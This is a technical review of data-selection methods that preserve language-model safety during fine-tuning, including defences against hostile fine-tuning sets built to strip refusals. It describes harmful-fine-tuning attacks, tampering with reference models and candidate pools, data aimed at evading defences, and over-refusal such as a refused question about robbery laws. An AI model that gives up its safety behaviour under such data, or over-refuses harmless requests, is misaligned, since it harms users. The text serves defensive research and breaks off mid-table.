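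Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, found that a small safety set can also fail because the model overfits to it. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep its behaviour normal on other subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving these examples more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the fine-tuning task. A more varied safety dataset worked better, as did penalising changes in the model's output probabilities on the original examples.

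In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, every answer a user proposed was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including wrong answers about medicine and capital cities. Only examples of correcting users about greatest common divisors, not corrections about more distant subjects, solved the problem on that topic. Results varied widely between training runs, so the exact differences between methods are uncertain.

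A toy experiment shows more clearly how protection spreads. Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to assign colours to points, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. They then trained it to reverse the colours for words describing positive emotions, such as "happy", and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category, such as "pizza", usually restored accuracy on that word but not on the rest of its category. Examples with five different words from one category restored accuracy on more of that category, and some of the improvement spread to other categories. Words for negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the reversed category, were the hardest to protect.

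This suggests that a developer fine-tuning on research-data advice should put some privacy questions in the target set and reserve part of the budget for them. The examples should cover varied situations, since many versions of one privacy question could fail in the same way as repeated examples with "pizza".

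## How other ways of choosing safety examples perform

A likelihood-ratio selector is worth using only if it beats random choice and other simple rules for picking safety examples. Researchers have tested several alternatives to it on safety data. Some need only labels, while others use the model's hidden states, gradients or generated answers.

### Random choice, and refusals spread over categories

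*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* has the clearest measurements of how randomly chosen safety examples perform. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from the pool of 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues introduced.

Pham and colleagues used WildGuard to sort that pool into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmless requests. One of the refused harmless requests was to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the reason given was that robbery is illegal. They then tested each type separately by adding 50 examples of it. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most, and helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed about the same.

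Their most reliable selector keeps only refusals of harmful requests and draws equally from each harm category, as labeled by a language model. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to 700 harmful prompts, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random | Spread over categories | Refusals only, spread over categories |
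|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 150 examples, random choice lowers the harm score by more than a third. Spreading the examples over categories lowers it by another 0.16, and keeping only refusals lowers it by 0.13 more. With 1,000 examples, the full method's score is only 0.04 lower than random choice's, which is within the margin of error. The advantage also shrinks on a second benchmark, SALAD-Bench. With 150 examples, the attack success rate was 27.4% for random choice and 20.4% for the full method. With 1,000, the rates were 7.1% and 6.3%.

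By interpolation between the rows, 100 selected examples perform about as well as 135 random ones, 150 about as well as 205, and 250 about as well as 325. Adding 55 random examples to a run with 20,000 task examples takes almost no compute, so selection is useful here mainly if good safety examples are scarce or if adding more would cause too much over-refusal. Over-refusal did rise as Pham and colleagues added examples.

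The paper's abstract claims a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches a fall in the harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.39, which a related selector achieved with 100 examples. But 100 is 0.5% of the 20,000 training examples, ten times the stated share, and 100 random examples reduced harmfulness by 22%. The related selector picks the refusals most similar to BeaverTails examples in each category, so it makes only one selection at each size. It scored 1.44 with 150 examples, slightly worse than with 100, so the 1.39 may be partly luck.

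Despite the paper's title, the main experiment may not measure forgetting, because it appears to start from the pretrained LLaMA 2 7B rather than the chat version. If so, it mostly shows how well the examples teach safety to a model that had little. A smaller test included aligned models. With 100 examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.83 with random choice and 0.70 with refusals spread over categories, and Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 1.09 and 0.97. Spreading refusals over categories therefore also beat random choice on aligned models, but the paper doesn't give these models' scores before fine-tuning or after fine-tuning without safety data, so it's unclear how much lost safety either method recovered.

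### The gap between the reference answer and the model's own

A refusal may be a good example and still teach the model nothing, because the model would have refused anyway. DataRx, the method from Zhang and colleagues, looks for requests where the answer in the pool is more of a refusal than the answer the model gives by itself. It works as follows:

1. Collect 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to harmful requests, covering 20 categories. Run each through the aligned model and record the hidden state at the last token, which is the list of numbers that a layer computes there. In each layer, average the refusals to get a refusal centre and the harmful answers to get a compliance centre.
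2. Have the aligned model answer every request in the candidate pool.
3. Give the pool's answer and the model's own answer a refusal score each. In each layer, this is the cosine similarity to the refusal centre minus the cosine similarity to the compliance centre. Average it over all layers.
4. Subtract the score of the model's own answer from the score of the pool's answer, and select the examples with the largest gaps. Only refusals of harmful requests are eligible.

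For the question about slipping an insect into someone's food, the pool's answer starts to help and scores −0.108, while the model's own refusal scores 0.164. The gap of −0.271 puts the example near the bottom of the ranking. For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the pool's refusal scores 0.140 and the model's own answer scores −0.100. The gap of 0.240 puts this example near the top.

In the second example, Zhang and colleagues describe the model's own answer as containing harmful suggestions, but the part they print warns that defacing the monument is illegal and a bad idea. The gap may partly measure bluntness. If so, selecting examples by the gap would train the model to replace polite warnings with flat refusals. In their tests on mathematics fine-tuning, they also found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal.

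The main experiments add one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks. "Spread refusals" is the selector from Pham and colleagues.

| Model and pool | Task data only | Random | Spread refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, BeaverTails | 20.24% | 59.23% | 27.89% | 13.70% |
| Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | 19.06% | 50.08% | 22.65% | 12.29% |
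| Mistral, BeaverTails | 78.75% | 88.31% | 71.72% | 62.43% |
| Llama3, Aegis | 20.24% | 7.50% | 6.04% | 4.31% |
| Qwen2.5, Aegis | 19.06% | 13.77% | 5.65% | 4.64% |
| Mistral, Aegis | 78.75% | 37.77% | 32.90% | 29.96% |

The fall from 59.23% to 13.70% is far larger than any that Pham and colleagues reported, but most of it comes from avoiding bad examples in the BeaverTails pool. Spread refusals account for 31 of the 46 points, and DataRx's ranking accounts for the other 14 or so. Compared with using no safety data, DataRx lowers the rate by only 6.5 points.

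Pham and colleagues started from a pool written to be safe, so their random examples were already useful. Aegis is the fairer comparison because random examples from it also help. On Aegis, DataRx beats random choice by 3 to 9 points and beats spread refusals by 1 to 3. Pham and colleagues also showed how much the pool matters. They had GPT-4o mini write refusals for about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails requests, which cost around $0.70. At every size, random examples from this rewritten set protected better than random examples from the BeaverTails pairs labelled safe.

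DataRx's ranking seems to improve safety even after unsafe answers have been removed. Zhang and colleagues applied it to examples generated with GR-SAP, which had already replaced unsafe answers with refusals. Compared with random choice from that pool, DataRx lowered the attack success rate from 11.99% to 3.40% for Llama3, from 9.97% to 4.73% for Qwen2.5 and from 53.67% to 50.33% for Mistral. This is the best evidence so far that ranking good refusals can matter.

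Another test compared choosing examples by the full gap with choosing them by the pool answer's refusal score alone. The gap gave a lower attack success rate for all three models and both pools. For Llama3, the rate was 0.67% instead of 3.36% with Aegis, and 3.22% instead of 6.74% with BeaverTails. So taking into account what the model already does helps, as in the earlier test where every prompt had the same refusal.

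Small differences between methods are less certain. The paper gives DataRx's result for Llama3 with BeaverTails as 13.70% in one place and 17.19% in another. With Aegis, DataRx's advantage over random choice is 3.2 points in one table and 1.1 in the other. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Aegis examples, Llama3's attack success rate after mathematics training on GSM8K was 5.37% with random choice and 0.91% with DataRx. The corresponding rates were 21.75% and 15.00% after coding, and 12.03% and 10.58% after translation. Selection made little difference for translation, where the rate without any safety data was 13.96%.

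Rewriting safety examples can work about as well as selecting them. Zhang and colleagues had another model rewrite random safety examples in the format and style of the task data. With Aegis, this lowered Mistral's attack success rate to 30.14%, practically the same as with DataRx. Having the model restate the reference answers in its own words was less successful. With Aegis, Llama3's attack success rate was 12.22% using the restated answers, worse than the 7.50% using the originals.

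### Examples that conflict with the task update

DataRx ranks the pool before fine-tuning, so it doesn't know which refusals the new task will disturb. DualSelect, from Chen and colleagues, uses gradients to find out. It gives each safety example j the score

loss(j) − (μ/λ) · cos(g_j, g_task)

where g_j is the gradient of the example's loss, g_task is the average gradient of the task data, and μ/λ sets the weight of the second term. A negative cosine means the two gradients point in opposing directions, so an update that helps with the task makes the refusal less likely.

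Suppose μ/λ is 1. A refusal with a loss of 1.4 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 1.2. Another with a lower loss of 1.0 but a cosine of −0.5 scores 1.5. DualSelect ranks the second higher because training on the task works against that refusal.

The method selects the top tenth of the safety pool and refreshes the selection once per epoch. It doesn't mix these examples into the task data. Instead, it discards task examples that conflict with them and adds a fraction ρ of their average gradient to every update. For a small enough step, the corrected update lowers the loss on the selected safety examples if

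ρ > −c · ‖g_task‖ / ‖g_safe‖

where g_safe is their average gradient and c is its cosine with the task gradient. If c is −0.3 and the gradients are equally long, ρ must be above 0.3. Chen and colleagues got the best balance of safety and task performance with ρ at 0.2. In their runs the two gradients were almost at right angles on average, so a small correction was often enough.

One experiment varied only how the safety examples were picked. Each run fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on REDORCA with the same task examples and the same correction strength. The figures are average win rates against ordinary fine-tuning on two safety tests, so 50% means no improvement.

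| How to pick the safety examples | Safety win rate |
|---|---|
| Random, picked once | 80.83% |
| Random, picked again each epoch | 81.71% |
| Highest loss, picked once | 82.94% |
| High loss and agreement with the task, refreshed | 83.86% |
| High loss and conflict with the task, picked once | 84.48% |
| High loss and conflict with the task, refreshed | 87.98% |

Even with random safety examples, the method gains almost 31 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and choosing the examples well adds another seven. Selection may also account for part of the 31 points, because DualSelect used its own chosen safety examples to filter the task data used in every row.

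About half of the seven points come from a list that stays fixed throughout training. This is encouraging for simpler methods, but the list still depends on the task because it uses the average conflict with that task's data. The sets that DualSelect chose for two batches of task data shared 19% of their combined examples. Chen and colleagues give 1% as the figure for random sets, but two random sets that each contain a tenth of the pool should share about 5%. Both figures are well below 19%, so some safety examples conflict with many kinds of task data.

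Chen and colleagues also checked whether the protection reached safety prompts outside the pool. They trained for 50 steps and measured how far the model's predictions on 1,024 such prompts had drifted from those of the aligned model. Compared with training on the task alone, DualSelect's safety examples reduced the median drift by 0.046 nats and fixed ones by 0.025. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

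The full DualSelect method also did well on absolute measures. After fine-tuning on REDORCA, the attack success rate was 52.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 47.2% with a fixed set of safety examples mixed in and 15.8% with DualSelect. The refusal rates on harmless requests were 4.7%, 7.9% and 5.8%, respectively. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, the attack success rates were 38.4%, 33.6% and 14.6%, in the same order.

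None of these runs used DualSelect's choices for plain rehearsal, so the benefit there could be smaller. The test was also favourable, because the safety pool, the harmful task data and one of the safety tests all come from Anthropic's collections.

### Learning the selection

Bilevel methods give each example an adjustable weight instead of defining a good example in advance. They train a model on the weighted data and then change the weights to improve that model's safety.

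Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use this approach to filter task data. They train two copies of the aligned model side by side. Copy A learns from the weighted task data and a set of safe examples, while copy B learns from the weighted task data alone. For each task example z, they calculate

loss under A − loss under B = log p_B(z) − log p_A(z)

A positive value means that learning the safe examples made z harder to predict, so SEAL lowers its weight. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1.8 under A and 1.1 under B, the difference is 0.7, so the answer moves down the ranking.

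SEAL's score is a likelihood ratio that changes during training. With the sign reversed, it is very close to the ideal score for safety rehearsal, which compares a model that has learned both the task and the target set with one that has learned only the task. A developer could therefore use SEAL's two models to score a pool of refusals instead of the task data, although nobody seems to have tried this.

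Compared with random selection, SEAL raised the win rate by 8.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7% for Merlinite-7B. Shen and colleagues also offer a version that saves memory by dropping copy B, which assumes that a large model can fit all the task data almost perfectly. The score then uses only the loss under A, so it no longer separates unsafe examples from those that are merely hard to predict.

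Pharmacist, from Liu and colleagues, selects examples for a model's initial safety training and has to prepare for fine-tuning that hasn't happened yet. It therefore simulates an attack. In each round, it takes a training step on the weighted safety data and then a step on harmful data. It raises the weight of safety examples that leave the model with a lower loss on a separate set of safe answers after the harmful step. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

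f(θ(w) − α∇h(θ(w)))

where θ(w) is the model after the safety step, h is the loss on harmful data, α is the size of the harmful step and f is the loss on the separate safe answers. The exact calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues treat that part as a constant.

About half of each of two pools of alignment data was selected and used to align Llama2-7B. The model was then fine-tuned on mathematics, with 0% to 30% of the fine-tuning data harmful. TaskVary, an earlier method, selects the safety examples least similar to the task data. The table gives the average share of harmful replies.

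| Pool | All examples | Random half | TaskVary | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 62.08% | 65.12% | 76.72% | 61.58% |
| RepNoise-Refusal | 25.92% | 29.52% | 29.28% | 25.88% |

Pharmacist beats random choice by about 3.5 points in both pools and does as well as using the whole pool. The choice of pool matters much more than how examples are selected from it. When the mathematics data contained nothing harmful, 57.5% of replies were harmful after alignment with all of BeaverTails, compared with 2.3% after alignment with all of RepNoise-Refusal.

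### Distance from safe and harmful examples

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes Safety Optimal Transport (SOT). Like SEAL, SOT filters and reweights task data rather than choosing rehearsal examples. It searches for weights that move the task data as a whole towards a set of safe examples and away from a set of harmful ones.

To measure the distance between two sets, SOT uses *optimal transport*. If each example is a pile of sand whose size is its weight, the distance is the least work needed to rearrange one set of piles into the other, counting both the amount of sand and how far it moves. The distance between two examples depends on the similarity of their hidden states in the aligned model. SOT then minimises

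(1 − λ) · distance to the safe set − λ · distance to the harmful set

with λ set to 0.5. The safe set contains just 50 trusted examples of the task, and the harmful set contains 5,000 BeaverTails examples.

In the main experiment, a tenth of the 5,000 task examples were harmful, and each selection method kept 80% of the data. One of the methods, DSIR, scores text by a likelihood ratio based on word counts. The results below are the shares of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

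| Fine-tuning task | All data | Random 80% | SEAL | DSIR | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimOrca (general instructions) | 42.6% | 36.0% | 36.1% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| AGNews (news classification) | 29.1% | 23.9% | 28.8% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 37.1% | 39.9% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 40.3% | 48.2% | 39.2% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

SOT did best on all four tasks, but DSIR came close without using a neural network. DSIR's one clear weakness was on the news task, where accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 87.6% using all the data and 85.9% using SOT. SEAL did no better than random selection on two of the four tasks, perhaps because it had only 50 safe examples to learn from.

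DSIR had mixed results in the TOSS experiments but succeeds here, probably because it selects by topic. A word-count model of 50 mathematics problems gives low scores to anything that isn't mathematics, including every harmful conversation hidden in the data. In one of SOT's own tests, which supports this explanation, replacing the 50 task examples with general safe examples raised the share of harmful replies on SlimOrca to 54.3%, higher than with no selection.

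This suggests that a likelihood ratio may not give similar results in rehearsal. If every prompt in a refusal pool is about something harmful, the score can't use topic to tell good examples from bad.

In the same tests, 22.4% of replies were harmful with the safe reference set alone, 44.1% with the harmful set alone and 19.7% with both, so most of the benefit came from the safe set. In TOSS, the utility-oriented model alone didn't improve safety, so the harmful reference was essential. A developer therefore can't assume that either reference will matter more in a new setting.

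### Similarity to the task data

TaskVary is based on the idea that safety training lasts longer if its examples are unlike the later task data, because training on similar text might overwrite what the model learned from them. If this is right, a developer should look for refusals that are unlike the task data.

Liu and colleagues' results for TaskVary are mixed at best. In the RepNoise-Refusal pool, it did better than random choice when 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful (15.7% against 17.4%, and 23.2% against 26.5%). It did worse when none of the data was harmful and when the share was 20% or more, so the averages for TaskVary and random choice are almost equal. TaskVary did much worse than random choice throughout in BeaverTails, and also when the later task was sentiment analysis or news classification. This may be because the least similar examples in a messy pool are just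 the most unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues' rewriting test also seems to conflict with TaskVary, because making safety examples look more like the task data improved protection. But TaskVary and rehearsal work at different stages. TaskVary chooses examples for safety training that ends before the model sees the task data, so later training can overwrite what the model learned from them. Rehearsal mixes safety examples with the task data, so refusals in the style of the task can teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the same format. There is little reason to prefer dissimilar examples for rehearsal, and both tests suggest that similarity is a poor criterion by itself.

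### How much room random choice leaves

Selection may matter little once the pool is clean. In Pham and colleagues' tests with 1,000 examples, random choice came close to spread refusals (0.57 against 0.53), although their best selector at that size scored 0.47. Pharmacist's learned weights gained only a few points, and DualSelect kept most of its advantage when its safety examples were random. Guo and colleagues needed just ten safety examples to restore a damaged model's refusals. If so few are enough, it may not matter much which ones they are. For general instruction data, Nayak and colleagues found that the rankings from two low-compute methods were only weakly related to the loss after training.

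The argument is strong for repair after fine-tuning, when the model is no longer training on task data. It is weaker for rehearsal, where task examples may outnumber safety examples a hundred to one. DataRx's results on GR-SAP data suggest that the choice of examples can still matter in a fairly clean pool, at least for Llama3 and Qwen2.5 at a high learning rate. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, selection helped most with 100 to 250 examples and made little difference with 50 or 1,000, probably because 50 examples are too few to teach much and 1,000 random ones cover most of what the model needs.

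A random sample of refusals from a cleaned pool, spread across harm categories, is the harder baseline for a likelihood ratio to beat. It needs a guard model and category labels but no reference models. On Aegis data, it came within three points of DataRx for every model.

### Which signals a likelihood ratio could reproduce

The methods above rely on quite different signals, and two reference models could supply some of them.

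| Signal | What the published method uses | Can likelihoods replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer refuses a harmful request | Classifier labels | Partly |
| The examples cover many kinds of harm | Category labels | No |
| The model's own answer is worse (DataRx) | Hidden states and a generated answer | Partly, but the generated answer is still necessary |
| The example conflicts with the task (DualSelect) | Gradients | Approximately |
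| The example fits the safe data better than the task data (SEAL) | Two models in training | Yes, this is already a likelihood ratio |
| The example makes safety survive an attack (Pharmacist) | Gradients through simulated training | No |
| The example is near safe data and far from harmful data (SOT) | Hidden states | Partly |

DualSelect's conflict term is the most promising one to imitate. By the same first-order approximation that linked the likelihood ratio to influence functions, one small task update with learning rate η changes the loss on safety example j by

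new loss − old loss ≈ −η g_j · g_task

The left side is the forgetting score after one update. If the dot product is −2 and η is 0.01, the loss rises by 0.02. A developer can therefore estimate the conflict by training briefly on the task data and scoring the pool before and after, which needs two forward passes per example and no per-example gradients. The match isn't exact, because DualSelect uses the cosine, which ignores gradient length, while the forgetting score also rises with length. Ranking by the forgetting score will therefore favour examples with large gradients, even if they conflict only mildly with the task.

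DataRx is harder to imitate because it needs an answer from the aligned model for every request. Its hidden-state score could be replaced with a likelihood ratio between a refusal-tuned model and a safety-degraded one, applied to both the pool's answer and the aligned model's own, but the aligned model would still have to generate those answers. Using only the probability that the aligned model assigns to the pool's refusal would avoid that step, but this score would be sensitive to wording, as the implicit reward is.

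A likelihood ratio scores each example separately, so it can't ensure coverage of the harm categories. It can rank examples within each category, but only after something else has assigned the categories. Ranking within assigned categories would be easy to test against the rule from Pham and colleagues. Both methods would select the same number of refusals from each category, but the Pham rule would select them at random and the other method would use the forgetting score. Any difference between the resulting models would then come from the ranking.

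## When the fine-tuning data are hostile

Several of the experiments above mixed harmful examples into the task data, because a company that fine-tunes models for customers can't assume that every customer is honest. A *hostile fine-tuning set* is task data that someone has put together to weaken the model's safety behaviour. Rehearsal can help against such a set only if the company runs the training, since someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it privately can leave the safety examples out.

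### What the hostile party controls

A customer normally controls only the task data. A likelihood ratio between a fixed target model and a fixed background model doesn't use those data, so nothing the customer uploads can change which refusals it selects. This also means that it selects the same refusals for film reviews as for fraud instructions. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, accept the same limit for a method that hardens a model before any customer data arrive, since the provider can't tailor the defence to an attack it hasn't seen. Their results come from ten prompts and one training run per setting, which is too little to show how well the method works.

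The forgetting score and DualSelect's conflict score do adapt, because they measure what the task data do to each refusal. If the uploaded file is full of fraud instructions, refusals about fraud will tend to move up the ranking. This is useful, but it also means the customer's text influences which refusals go into a small rehearsal set. A minimum quota for each kind of harm limits that influence.

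In TOSS-Pro, Li and colleagues retrain the safety-degraded reference model on high-scoring task examples. This provides more information but also makes the method more vulnerable to hostile data, because a customer who controls the task data also controls part of that model's training data.

A hostile party who can add examples to the candidate pool can influence any selection method, including random choice. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates are hostile and the budget is 1,000 examples. A random draw will include about ten hostile examples. A good ranking will include none, but if the hostile examples happen to score highly, they could fill the whole budget. Ranking therefore makes the worst case much worse. The remedy is to check the selected examples as well as the pool, with a guard model and by reading them, which is feasible for a thousand short refusals.

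Tampering with the data that train a reference model is more serious, because it can shift the score of every candidate. The effect depends on which model trains on the tampered data. Suppose a refusal has a loss of 1.0 under the target model and 2.0 under the background model, so it scores 1.0. If tampered data teach the target model to comply with harmful requests, its loss on the refusal might rise to 2.5, and the score would fall to −0.5. If they teach the background model to comply instead, its loss might rise to 3.5, and the score would rise to 2.5. The target set therefore needs the most protection. The forgetting score has an advantage because only its background model trains on the suspect data.

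The defence papers below all assume that the hostile party controls the task data and nothing else.

### Why refusals and harmful answers compete

Refusals and harmful answers push the same probability in opposite directions. Suppose the training data contain a refusals and b harmful answers to requests that the model can't tell apart, and let q be its probability of refusing. The loss on that choice is

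−a log q − b log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = a / (a + b). With 100 harmful answers, 100 refusals lead to a refusal rate of 50%, and it takes 900 to reach 90%. The number of refusals has to grow in proportion to the number of harmful answers, which the developer doesn't know.

Real training differs from this in ways that can make refusal more or less likely. It starts from a model that already refuses and usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, both of which favor refusal. But harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so they carry more weight when the software averages the loss over tokens.

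In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested plain rehearsal against three kinds of hostile data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 hostile examples, with or without 100 of the safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates, where any reply without a standard refusal phrase counts as a success. The last column gives the results for their own filter, described below.

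| Hostile examples | No defence | Rehearsal | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to harmful requests | 98% | 93% | 1% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | 16% | 0% | 6% |
| Identity-shifting examples, whose harm is implicit | 75% | 8% | 1% |

Rehearsal did better than the filter on the red-teaming conversations and nearly as well on the identity-shifting examples, but it was almost useless against direct harmful answers. The training data contained equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers, so the formula predicts a refusal rate of 50%, but the model refused only 7% of requests. Rehearsal did no better when news classification, mathematics or science questions replaced the summaries, and the attack still succeeded 93% to 96% of the time.

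Two other papers varied the share of harmful data while testing Lisa, a method similar to rehearsal. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on the task data, and it penalises large changes to the weights. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used film reviews as the task, and *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used grade-school mathematics. Both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples. The figures are percentages of replies that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

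| Harmful share of task data | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, Lisa | Mathematics, no defence | Mathematics, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 0.90 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 21.90 | 14.50 | 10.68 | 3.05 |
| 10% | 33.70 | 23.70 | 15.59 | 3.82 |
| 15% | 49.30 | 31.20 | 19.06 | 4.62 |
| 20% | 61.70 | 39.10 | 23.94 | 5.86 |

Lisa always helps, but its harmful replies increase with the share of harmful fine-tuning data, in line with the formula. The choice of task explains about half of the difference between the two papers at a 20% share, since Lisa's figure for film reviews in Nguyen and colleagues' set-up was 22.94%.

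### Bayesian Data Scheduler

The defence from Hu, Shen and colleagues, Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), reduces the weight of harmful examples instead of trying to outnumber them. It trains on the task data together with a set of harmful requests and safe answers, and repeats two steps:

1. Update the model on a batch of safe examples and a batch of task examples, multiplying the loss on each task example by its current weight.
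2. Raise the weights of task examples whose loss is below the weighted average, and lower the others.

If vᵢ is the share of the total weight that example i holds, ℓᵢ is its loss and ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss, its raw weight changes in proportion to

vᵢ (ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ)

If three examples have equal shares and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 2.4, their average loss is 1.2, and their raw weights change in proportion to 0.23, 0.17 and −0.40. The safe examples keep training the model to refuse, so harmful answers remain hard to predict and keep losing weight. The method also adds random noise to each update, so the final weights can be interpreted in Bayesian terms as samples from a probability distribution.

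BDS's derivation starts from a likelihood ratio much like SEAL's and, like SEAL's memory-saving version, drops the model fitted only to the task data. A hard but harmless example could therefore lose weight too. This problem does not show up in accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, when a tenth of the data were harmful, BDS reached 18.3%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

On film reviews, BDS kept the rate of harmful replies between 1.1% and 1.6%, whatever share of the fine-tuning data was harmful, from zero to 90%. The rate was between 0.8% and 1.9% when the harmful examples came from datasets unlike the safe set. Each epoch took less than 2% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

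These results are less relevant to rehearsal than they look, because BDS appears to start from a Llama-2-7B model without safety training and to teach safety and the task together. When Hu, Shen and colleagues left out the safe examples, 77.9% of replies were harmful, so the safe examples serve as the model's initial safety training. The model also fully refused 21.2% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

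Overlap between the datasets may also have helped. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier work with BeaverTails, the source of the safe and harmful examples here, often used some of the same examples in the alignment, attack and test sets. BDS largely follows the set-up of that earlier work.

The BDS paper shows that selecting data by likelihood ratio can make a model less safe. When DSIR, the word-counting method, selected task data to match the safe set, 56.1% of the model's replies were harmful, compared with 33.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the safe set consists of answers to harmful requests. Its vocabulary is closer to a harmful example's than to a film review's, so DSIR may have preferred the hostile examples. DSIR did well in the SOT experiments, where the target was a set of trusted task examples. A target set that works for choosing refusals can therefore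 be wrong for filtering task data.

### Antibody

Antibody, the method from Nguyen and colleagues, acts both before and during fine-tuning. The provider first trains the model on refusals while keeping its loss on harmful answers *flat*, so that a small training step towards those answers barely lowers their loss. As a result, harmful task examples start with small gradients. The provider also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to refuse after it.

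During fine-tuning, each task example with prompt x and answer y gets the score

r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(refusal | x)

where the refusal is a generic one. The weights within a batch are proportional to exp(r). Suppose a mathematics solution has a log-likelihood of −6 and a refusal of the same question has −12, so the solution scores 6. If a harmful answer has −14 and a refusal of that request has −4, it scores −10. In a batch of these two, the solution gets practically all the weight.

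Like BALIGN's reference margin, this score compares two responses under one model. It needs no separate reference model, but the model that assigns the weights is also learning from the suspect data. If that model drifts towards compliance, harmful answers gain weight. The simulated harmful step is meant to prevent this.

When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, 23.94% of replies were harmful after ordinary alignment and fine-tuning. Flat alignment lowered this to 13.02%, the weights to 4.44%, and training against the simulated step to 1.24%. With Antibody, fewer than 1.3% of replies were harmful at every proportion of harmful data up to 25%. Nguyen and colleagues built separate alignment, attack and test sets, so overlap between them doesn't explain these figures.

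Antibody was much weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where 24.18% of replies were harmful. Lisa's rate was 11.44%, with answers of almost the same quality, though this comparison comes from a single run. One possible cause is that the formula uses the total log-likelihood, which falls as an answer gets longer, so a long harmless answer may score worse than a short harmful one.

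The main tests of Antibody used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but harmful replies rose markedly at 10⁻⁴. Zhang and colleagues found good task accuracy at 2 × 10⁻⁴, so customers may well want rates at which Antibody no longer protects the model. Antibody also takes more compute, with alignment taking 5.81 hours instead of 1.00 and each fine-tuning job taking 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

### GradShield

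GradShield filters the task data before training. Hu, Huang and colleagues noticed that aligned models nearly always begin their replies to harmful requests with "I", and that harmful fine-tuning quickly changes this to "Sure". They therefore measure safety by

S = log p("I" | x) − log p("Sure" | x)

for a harmful request x, and score each task example by the dot product of its training gradient and the gradient of S. Training moves the weights against the training gradient, so a high score means that learning the example would make "Sure" more likely relative to "I". A single request is enough, since scores from one request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

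The full procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune on all the task data and test the model's safety. If it passes, stop.
2. Score every example with the original aligned model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores, and then two. If two fit much better, set the cut-off between the groups. Otherwise, set it two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Remove the examples above the cut-off, fine-tune the original model again and repeat the tests. If the model is still unsafe, lower the cut-off. If it has become poor at the task, raise it.

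When 10% or 30% of the data was harmful, one search for a cut-off was enough, with attack success rates of 1% and 2% respectively. When 50% was harmful, the rate was 26% after one search and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two searches.

GradShield is better at finding implicit harm than content-based filters. Llama Guard, a guard model, reduced attack success from 98% to 7% for the direct harmful answers, but only from 75% to 53% for the identity-shifting examples. GradShield reduced it to 1% for both.

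Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, which Hu, Huang and colleagues describe as a 25% overhead for a four-epoch job. That figure excludes repeated fine-tuning. If a hostile set needs one round of filtering, the job takes two training runs and a scoring pass, or up to 2.25 times as long as a single run.

They also tested the filter with a compromised reference model. They scored a fixed mixture of harmless and harmful data with checkpoints from a model that had trained on harmful examples, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on the data the filter kept. Those copies became highly harmful. Checkpoints that had seen only harmless data continued to filter well. A likelihood ratio with a compromised target model could fail in the same way, so the target model should never train on customer data.

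### Data designed with the defence in mind

Most of these experiments, like the main tests of TOSS and Pharmacist, add openly harmful examples to harmless ones. But an attacker who knows about the defence may design the data to evade it.

| Defence | Harmful share in openly harmful mixtures | Less familiar or less obvious data | Data aimed at the defence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
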